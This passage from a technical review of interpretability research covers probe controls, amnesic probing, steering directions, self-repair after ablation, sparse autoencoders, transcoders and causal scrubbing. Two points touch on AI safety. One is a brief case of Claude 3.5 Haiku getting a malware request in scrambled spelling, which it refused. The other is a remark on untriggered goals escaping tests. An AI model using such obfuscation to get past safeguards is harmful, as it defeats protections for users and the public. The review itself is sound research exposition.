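The clearest addition is a baseline that uses only the input text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities a user's query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, its probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.09% of the time, against roughly 62% for the stronger classifiers given only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier based on short strings of characters, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires one of its probes to beat a word-frequency baseline by at least 10 points. *Excess Separability* calls for both a random-label task and the strongest surface classifier that researchers can build. Adding a text-only baseline seems a real improvement because it tests whether the property can be read from the surface of the text, a possibility that neither random labels nor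 code length can exclude.

### What each control rules out

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the property, because none of them changes anything inside the network. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a linear probe is highly accurate but steering along the same direction has no reliable effect on behaviour. Amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether behaviour changes, is one response to that gap. When a probe does well against them, the controls rule out the following:

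- Untrained network: the score comes from the architecture and a scrambled copy of the input, with no contribution from training.
- Random tag for each word type: the probe could have done as well by recognising words and memorising a label for each.
- Shuffled labels: the score comes from leaked test data or a wrong figure for chance.
- Classifier that sees only the text: the property is just as easy to read from the surface cues that the classifier uses.
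- Description length: the accuracy depends on a very large probe or a very large number of examples.
- Probe with the form of a network component: extracting the property takes machinery that the component lacks.

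## How often do models hold information they do not use?

In one sense, models nearly always hold information they do not use. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations, so a layer holds everything about its prompt, and no answer depends on all of it. The question is more interesting for information that a simple probe can read, because researchers are tempted to treat it as part of how the model reaches its answer. Nobody has estimated how often such information goes unused, since that would take a fair sample of properties and each study picks its own. Several studies have found properties that are easy to decode but make no measurable difference to the output, and some have found states that affect the output although a probe can barely read them.

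### Training on data where a property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help tell the three answers apart. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of the whole dataset, then probed both for tense. They did the same for whether the subject, or the object, was singular or plural.

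The restriction made almost no difference to the probes. For one recurrent encoder, probes recovered tense with 82.79% accuracy after past-only training and 82.93% after ordinary training, where chance was 50%. Across four encoders and three properties, the restricted training never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Memorised vocabulary can't explain this, because the words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not occur in its test sentences.

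Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same encoder started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, tense accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. Even with random vectors, the encoders kept some tense information, both when it could not help (63.07% after past-only training) and when it could (63.75% after ordinary training).

Ravichander and colleagues' automatic filter agreed with the standard tense labels on only about 89% of sentences, so the past-only set contained some exceptions, though probably too few for the model to benefit from tracking tense. A more important weakness is that they never changed an activation. They showed that a property can be decodable when training gave the model no reason to use it, which is slightly different from showing that the model does not use it. They also tested only small encoders that predate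 today's language models.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by deleting a property from the activations and measuring the damage. Their method trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then removes the direction w that the classifier relies on:

h ← h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

After one direction is removed, a new classifier trained on what remains of the activation will usually find another direction that predicts the property. The method removes that one too, and continues until a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. When there are many labels, each round removes several directions. The network then continues its computation from the altered activation.

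Removing hundreds of directions would lower any network's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They ran the test on the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
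|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of decodable but unused information. Probes find them with over 83% accuracy, but removing them makes word prediction very slightly better. Models do use part of speech, since deleting even the coarse tags lowers word prediction accuracy by 28 points more than deleting random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word prediction accuracy (p = 0.871), although six data points are too few to reliably detect any but a very strong correlation.

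Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties BERT uses, because accuracy fell by 87 points when they removed 738 directions from its activations to erase this information. But removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much, which makes their evidence much less convincing. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the set-up. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly needed to reproduce it, but BERT was trained with the word hidden. With the word hidden, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.27%. The effect is small, but it has the opposite sign to the earlier one. Deleting phrase boundaries from earlier layers instead had the largest effect in the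 middle layers. So BERT seems to make some use of phrase boundaries, but not at the last layer when it can already see the word.

When the word was hidden, deleting part-of-speech information harmed BERT most at the last layer and around the third. But probes could recover this information accurately only towards the last layers. So around the third layer, BERT seems to depend on information that a linear probe recovers rather poorly.

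### Counting objects in an image

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found both kinds of mismatch in a single model, a vision transformer trained to count from 1 to 10 black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each patch a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses it to produce the answer.

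One experiment copied object A's activation from a run on an image with two objects, A and B, into a run on the same image with B erased. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1, even though object A is in both images. Object A's token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image, but linear probes recovered the count from object tokens only weakly in those layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90%, but swapping the object tokens no longer changed the answer.

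The CLS token showed a different mismatch. Probes read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping its value changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still copying information from the object tokens into CLS during the middle layers, so a swapped value doesn't last. By the final layers, they suggest, the copying has stopped, and information in the object tokens can no longer reach the classifier.

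The finding that the final-layer tokens are inert is more secure than the claim that the middle-layer tokens are causal but hard to decode, because the network's design explains the first. The probe had to identify the exact count from ten possibilities after training on only 750 images, with activations of 768 entries, while the swap only had to carry a difference between two particular images. In an image of three objects, swapping in one object's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the token carries a partial signal, something like "there is more elsewhere". A probe for that signal might have done well. Huang and Chang saw the same pattern on 20 image pairs, all in one small network.

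### Why unused information builds up

A transformer's layers add to the residual stream, so information from the input stays there unless some layer cancels it. Training favors cancelling it only if it interferes with the task. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which a model compared the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*. They inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random, though it did not affect the answer. Probes could still detect from the encoder's activations whether a string contained a *c*, well above chance. When the researchers shrank the encoder, the probes got worse while accuracy on the task held steady. Networks seem to drop information they don't need when they are short of capacity, and large language models have a lot of capacity.

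A property may also be readable only because it correlates with something the model does use. Suppose a probe predicts from the middle of a story that a character will soon die. The model may be planning the death, or the activation may encode a gloomy tone that helps predict the next word. In the second case, the model uses the tone, and the probe can predict the death only because the tone correlates with it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises this ambiguity about decodable information on future events.

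Sometimes the model does use the information, but not where the researcher tested. The counting network uses its object tokens before the final layers, and BERT uses phrase boundaries most in its middle layers. Hu and colleagues point to a parallel in people, where researchers can decode what kind of thing someone is looking at from much of the visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person will categorise it.

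A model may also use the information only on other inputs. When a model completes "When Ann and Bob left, Bob gave the keys to", certain attention heads copy the name "Ann" into the answer. Other heads contribute little until someone ablates the first group, so researchers initially took them for a separate kind of backup component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, note that these heads also copy names on other text when nothing is ablated. "Unused" therefore always means unused on a particular set of inputs, which matters for dormant pathways and for goals that the tested inputs never trigger.

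### Readable at step 1,000, and still no lever at the end

In the largest recent test, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) follows models through training. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout their training. It covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000, on four families of short-answer tasks. At every size, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards.

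Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and measured the change in the answer score, which is the logit (the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities) of the designated answer minus that of its best competitor. Random directions of the same length, added at the same place, gave a baseline:

z = (effect of the probe's direction − mean effect of random directions) / their standard deviation.

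In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so the effect of the probe's direction could not be distinguished from that of a random direction. Four of the other five values were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, so a push towards the answer made it less likely. The only positive value outside the range was 2.49, for the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would put about two of 48 values outside the range, so this one is probably due to chance. A smaller replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model, gave similar but weaker evidence.

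Xun concludes that information in a model becomes readable long before anyone can use it to steer the model, if that ever becomes possible. This seems right as a warning against assuming that a good probe gives a good steering direction. It is weaker as evidence that the models ignore the information, partly because of the size of the edit.

Every edit had length 1, but the activations grew during training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction rose from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so the edit went from about 26 times the typical size to less than half of it. The early edits push the network far outside its usual range, which could be why some of them backfired, while the late edits are much milder. Xun tried several strengths and found flat responses, but does not list them.

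The measurements were also coarse. No edit of length 1 changed the answer score by more than 0.016. In the two largest models, random directions typically changed it by 0.0286 and 0.0328, and under Xun's own rule any smaller effect counts as unresolved. The results for those models are therefore better described as inconclusive than as showing no effect.

### The probe's direction and the model's direction

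A larger edit might still have failed, because the direction that best predicts a property need not be the one the network uses. Suppose an activation is h = (z + n, n), where z is the property, +1 or −1, and n is a small nuisance value, +0.2 or −0.2. A probe with direction (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the nuisance and gives z exactly. Suppose the network instead adds the two entries and outputs the sign of z + 2n. This sign always equals z, so the network uses the property on every input. But adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the activation leaves the sum of the entries unchanged, so steering along the probe's direction has no effect on the output. Adding −2 to the first entry alone does change the output, from +1 to −1.

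Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this gap in three current models. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without the property, and let Σ describe how activations vary within each group. They considered the directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for nuisance variation, like (1, −1) in the example, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself, which is (1, 0) up to length. They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had a moderate λ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ managed only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had between 21% and 64% of the effect of Δμ. For sentiment it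 did about as well.

So a poorly chosen direction weakened steering in these models but did not eliminate it. The difference-of-means direction, Δμ, is not always the better choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that this kind of direction separated the cases best but steered badly. It scored 0.156 on the behavioural measure, while an average of several probes scored 0.530. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make correct answers more frequent. None worked consistently, though the evaluations were small. Researchers have no dependable way to choose a direction, so a steering experiment may fail only because they picked the wrong one.

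A single probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features from this shared set changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for random features. The 27% is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. On held-out statements the gap was narrower, 12.2% against 8.5%. The features that ranked high only on probe alignment therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but they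 shifted the probe's reading much more.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation avoids the problem of choosing how far to push, but the rest of the network can compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers react. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage should spread. After ablations in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Some attention layers contributed more than before,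 and some later layers that normally reduce the leading answer's logit reduced it less.

Rushing and Nanda found the same self-repair for single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair comes from normalization rather than backups. Before producing its answer, the model divides the final activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

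Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the apparent repair was there all along. They varied a neuron's signal about whether a statement was true, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much a later component r contributed to the model's verdict:

contribution of r = own + γλ,

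where own is a constant for that component. For 68 of 81 later components, the slope γ was reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. These 52 work against the neuron in proportion to its signal, even in the intact model, and ablating the neuron simply releases them. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at others fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). If this account is right, a small ablation effect can be the difference between a strong push and a strong counter-push, and counterweights would dampen a modest steering edit too.

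Self-repair is usually incomplete, so it is unlikely to fully hide an important component on varied text, but redundancy can hide more. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) tracked sparse-autoencoder features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Ablating features one at a time did not distinguish broad, long-lasting features from narrow ones. Ablating 51 long-lasting features together, across several layers, raised the smaller model's prediction loss by 0.90 nats, while ablating 52 narrow ones changed it by −0.01. The gap was smaller in the larger model, at 0.52 nats against 0.24. A researcher who tested each feature only separately could have dismissed the whole long-lasting group.

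Elazar and colleagues found a related problem when they deleted part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no input words masked. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The deletion removed what a linear classifier could read, but later layers rebuilt much of it from what remained. If such a deletion doesn't change a model's output, that may only be because the information survived.

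### Was it the right property?

A probe score of 0.990 at step 1,000 is also suspicious because the model had barely started to learn. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia's own answer score had an AUROC of 0.524 at that point, close to guessing, and reached 0.909 only at the end of training. The tasks contrasted answer formats, and a probe might recognise them from the wording of the prompt. Xun reports no text-only classifier or control task like Hewitt and Liang's to rule this out.

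Stecher and colleagues' results in the same family of models make it plausible that Xun's probes picked up a surface cue. By step 1,000, the 160-million-parameter model already had 73% of its long-lasting features, although its prediction loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. Roughly a third were weakly active at step 0, when the weights were still random. So some features respond to patterns in the input before the model can do much with them. If Xun's probes picked up features like these, steering along them tested whether the model uses the wording of the prompt, and we still don't know whether it uses its own estimate of the answer.

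## Does the model still compute the same thing when its activation is replaced by the explanation?

Probes and ablations mostly test one property at a time. Researchers can also check with a single test whether an explanation, such as a list of features, covers what matters in an activation. They run the model up to some layer, replace the activation h with ĥ, a version rebuilt from the explanation alone, and run the remaining layers. If the output stays the same, the explanation is faithful to the downstream computation on that input.

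### Scoring the substitute

A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token. The crudest score is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which the most probable token stays the same. A finer one is the KL divergence between the original distribution P and the new distribution Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Many papers instead report the *loss recovered*,

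(L_base − L_sub) / (L_base − L_orig),

where L is the cross-entropy loss on real text. L_orig is the loss of the intact model, L_sub the loss with ĥ in place, and L_base the loss after an ablation. A score of 1 means that the substitution cost nothing, and 0 means that it was as bad as the ablation.

The usual baseline sets the activation to zero, which inflates scores because it severely damages most models' predictions. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3, the substitute raises it to 3.5, and zeros raise it to 11. The substitute recovers 94% of the loss, even though the model typically gives the right token about 40% less probability than it did when intact. If the baseline is instead the average activation, and that gives a loss of 7, the same substitute recovers 87.5%.

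Loss recovered can also miss a change altogether. If the next word is "blue" and both versions give it a probability of 0.4, their losses on that word are equal, even if the second most likely word is "grey" for the original and "seven" for the substitute. The KL divergence would show this difference.

Researchers must also decide what to replace the parts that an explanation omits with. Suppose a component is always 4 or 6, at random, and a later layer fails if the component falls below 3. The component carries no information that the output needs, so an explanation can rightly omit it, but setting it to zero corrupts the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends replacing the component with its value on another, randomly chosen input. This keeps the usual range of values and removes only their connection to the current input. Using the average, 5, would also do no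 harm here, but the network never produces that value.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have used the substitution test most on sparse autoencoders. An SAE computes

a = ReLU(W h + b), ĥ = D a + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model whose activations have 768 entries. Their dictionaries started with 46,080 features. The standard training loss is

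‖h − ĥ‖² + φ Σ aᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by φ, penalises feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token.

Neither term includes the model's output. A small reconstruction error e changes the output by roughly J e, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the later layers. Squared error weights all directions equally, but J may amplify errors in some directions and cancel them in others. In the toy network whose output was sign(s), dropping s therefore removed a tenth of the variance but all of the behaviour.

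Braun and colleagues give a second reason for doubt. A larger dictionary can lower the squared error by splitting one feature into several narrower ones, and in the extreme it could have an entry for every data point. An SAE may therefore use much of its capacity to represent distinctions in the text that the network doesn't use.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more, and Gurnee called their errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but traced much of it to how the random points were chosen. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Random points chosen without accounting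 for this differ from the true activation mostly in directions where real activations vary little, and the model responds weakly to changes in those directions.

For a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved h along the difference between each pair. When they moved h as far as the SAE error did, the predictions generally changed by about as much. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 but considerably looser at some other layers. SAE errors therefore seem to affect predictions about as much as ordinary variation between activations does. This makes the errors less mysterious, but they still do harm because ordinary variation carries information through the model.

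The errors are also systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding features may do little to reduce the error there.

### Training on the output

An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the model's output. Braun and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty but replaced the reconstruction term with the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE, and called the result an end-to-end SAE. Another version also penalises squared error in the activations of all later layers. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that degrade its output by similar amounts. The model's loss without an SAE is 3.139.

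| SAE trained to match | Active features per token | Increase in loss | Error in later layers | Similar features after retraining from a new random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 0.145 | low | yes |
| The output | 27.5 | 0.144 | high | no |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | low | yes |

The end-to-end SAE needs fewer than half as many features as the standard one for the same loss, which means many of the standard SAE's features contribute little to the output. However, the activations in later layers are much further from their normal values, so the model may be computing a similar output in a different way, for example through a transformation in a later layer that it normally uses for something else. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starts also learn quite different features, which suggests that many lists of features can pass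 the same test. Requiring the later activations to match removes most of this freedom but uses about nine more features per token.

Lee and Heimersheim found another reason not to treat end-to-end features as the model's own. When they added single feature directions to the activation, directions from end-to-end SAEs did not affect the output more strongly than directions from standard SAEs. At similar sparsity, features from SAEs trained only to reproduce the model's output had the least effect.

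### Replacing every MLP

These experiments replaced one activation in a small model. By 2025, researchers were mainly using substitution to replace computations throughout a model. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders produces a *replacement model* made partly of readable features.

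Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models at Anthropic with *cross-layer* transcoders, whose features can write to every later MLP output as well as to their own layer's. With x^ℓ the residual stream at layer ℓ,

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x^ℓ), ŷ^ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a¹ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a^ℓ,

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training penalises the squared error of all the predictions, plus a sparsity term. This is the tool behind the experiment in which researchers swapped a Texas feature for a California one.

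The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, because each transcoder receives inputs already distorted by the ones before it.

A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values, and add to each layer an error term, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected version then reproduces the original model's output exactly, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. The explanation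 should be judged by how much the error terms contribute to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues measure this by tracing influence on the answer backwards through the features. With 10 million cross-layer features, 61% of the influence traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest to error terms, which have no explanation. With single-layer transcoders, only 37% traced back to the prompt. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit when most of a feature's important inputs are explained, was 0.80 for the cross-layer features and 0.78 for the single-layer transcoders.

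Averages like these hide bad cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal. Holding attention fixed also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B", but the explanation contains little more than an active feature for tokens following "(b)". The model picks out 1945 through its attention patterns, which the substitute copies without explaining.

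Some recent substitutes match the original model's outputs far more often. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time on the prompts studied. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition doesn't explain why it found no circuits of a certain kind in that model. That conclusion is too strong, because the replacement could produce the same token without using the original's circuit.

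Choosing between methods by reconstruction error alone can still favour the one that preserves the model's behaviour less well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests transcoders against sparse versions of the models' own MLP neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was lower than one neuron version's and higher than another's, but their KL divergence from the original output was substantially higher than that of any neuron version.

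### Substitution as a test of an algorithm

SAEs and transcoders rebuild an activation from numbers, while causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a proposed algorithm by swapping in activations from other inputs. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher claims that component A checks whether the first is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D reports whether either check succeeded, and nothing else matters. A should then hold the same answer on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the researcher can run the network on the first input with A's activation from the second. Anything irrelevant under the claim can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes random swaps throughout the network, wherever the hypothesis implies they are harmless, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

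Redwood Research tried it on a small transformer that decides whether brackets are balanced. The hypothesis named three attention heads and the checks they perform. Performance was scored so that 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. The model scored 88% and 84% under two versions of the hypothesis that also specified how some of those heads get their information, and 72% under a version that specified this for all three. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

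A second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "Aunt Sally" predicts "Sally" when it next reads "Aunt". The widely accepted account of how a two-layer model does this proved too simple, recovering only 35% of performance. Guided by the test, the researchers revised the account to let information flow along several more paths, and it then recovered 86%.

Passing the test is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than failing is against it. Redwood Research points out that the method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, just as the splices couldn't separate politeness from the word "please". Also, if a model has a component that suppresses some rule of thumb, and the rule happens to be right on all the test inputs, a hypothesis that ignores the component will look better than it should.

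Researchers have used causal scrubbing with some success on small models, but few have adopted it for large ones. One of its creators later commented that it is a nuisance to implement and that explanations score poorly on it because, in his view, they are bad explanations. His group gave up interpretability research partly because of the poor scores.

### The same output from a different mechanism

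A substitute that matches the original perfectly on the test data may still work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a short note that he describes as preliminary, constructs a case in which anyone can check this. The original network outputs the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Olah trains a transcoder to imitate the model on inputs whose entries are either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoder learns the right mechanism, with one feature for the positive side of each entry and one for the negative side.

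He then makes a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), appear 5% of the time. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that contributes

p · ReLU(λ (p·x) − b).

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, this feature is inactive unless the first three entries add up to more than 2. On p they add up to 3, so it contributes exactly (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), the correct output. The features for the three separate entries shift so that they stay inactive on p. This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three. But the transcoder has now memorised p, while the original network has nothing devoted to it.

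The outputs agree on p, so the substitution test detects no error. If the first entry rises from 1 to 1.1, the original changes only its first output, to 1.1. The memorising feature changes all three outputs to 1.1, as long as the other features stay silent. The transcoder therefore wrongly implies that the network's second output depends on the first input.

Olah's remedy uses this difference. He adds a penalty on the gap between the derivatives of the transcoder and those of the original,

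‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²,

which training can estimate cheaply by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. In the toy model the memorising feature disappears, though some of the other features remain slightly off. Olah doubts that one should match the derivatives of a real model exactly, because its neurons each take part in many features and this blurs the derivatives.

He also argues that the problem is limited, because a transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after each layer, and two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders relax this constraint, because an early feature can write directly to many later layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version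 collapses them into features at layer 1. The cross-layer version also hides a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model has that stage, the shorter explanation misdescribes the model's steps, even though it is easier to read.

Disturbing the substitute and the original in the same way lets us measure differences in how they compute. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their patched replacement models, which match the original's output exactly on the prompt, so comparing undisturbed outputs could not have shown any difference. One layer after the disturbance, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The explanations were therefore reasonably accurate about the next step but much less accurate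 about long chains of steps.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, apply a similar check to image classifiers. They select a small circuit of SAE features, set the others to their median values, and compute how much of the correct class's score survives, on the same kind of scale as loss recovered. For one model, their best circuits scored 94.1% and randomly chosen features scored 30.2%. Because this score reflects only final performance, they also ablate the circuit's features at one layer and measure how much the activations of its features at later layers fall. The average drop was 54.5%, against 35.6% for random circuits. The advantage over random features is much smaller on this internal measure, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

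### The labels play no part in the score

An SAE puts back numbers multiplied by directions. Someone could shuffle all the labels in its dictionary, so that the feature for French now bears the name "chess openings", and the loss recovered would not change. A good score therefore establishes that, on the tested inputs, the later layers needed nothing that the numbers left out. It is no evidence that the labels are right. (Causal scrubbing is a partial exception, because the descriptions determine which swaps it makes.)

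Labels have their own test, in which language models usually write a label for a feature and then try to use it to predict where the feature is active in other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score on this test means that an SAE has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

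In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and so were the reconstruction scores. A control in which every token got a fresh random vector each time it appeared scored near chance, so the test detects a lack of structure. But much of the text's structure survives random layers, as it did in the probing studies, and an SAE can find features in it. Loss recovered doesn't help compare trained and random networks, because a random network predicts so badly that no substitution meaningfully changes its loss.

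Heap and colleagues did find one difference. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in the random networks they mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word *river*" may be accurate for a feature like that, so the similar scores show that labels can be accurate even where the network has learned nothing, not that the labels are false.

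In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed either the SAE's feature directions or its activation patterns to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a probe had to predict properties from a few features. When the features were used to edit the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72, so even a test that changes the model did not distinguish the features found by training from those of the baselines.

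## How can an intervention show what a representation is used for?

Replacing an activation with an explanation of it shows whether the explanation leaves out anything needed to produce the output. It does not test whether the explanation describes each part correctly, which is why explanations with shuffled labels pass. To test the claim that a certain state stands for Texas and that the model uses it to look up a capital, researchers have to change that one state and check whether the output changes as predicted.

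Testing a representation's causal role requires a prediction about what the new output will be after the intervention. If a model stops answering "Austin" when someone suppresses an internal representation, that shows the representation is causally relevant to the answer, but it might have represented Texas, the American South, or merely the fact that the next word should be a place name.

### From Austin to Sacramento

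Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested both relevance and role in the Dallas experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might infer Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers split the model's activity into transcoder features and grouped those with related meanings under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They chose the groups and labels before measuring how changing the features in each group affected the real model.

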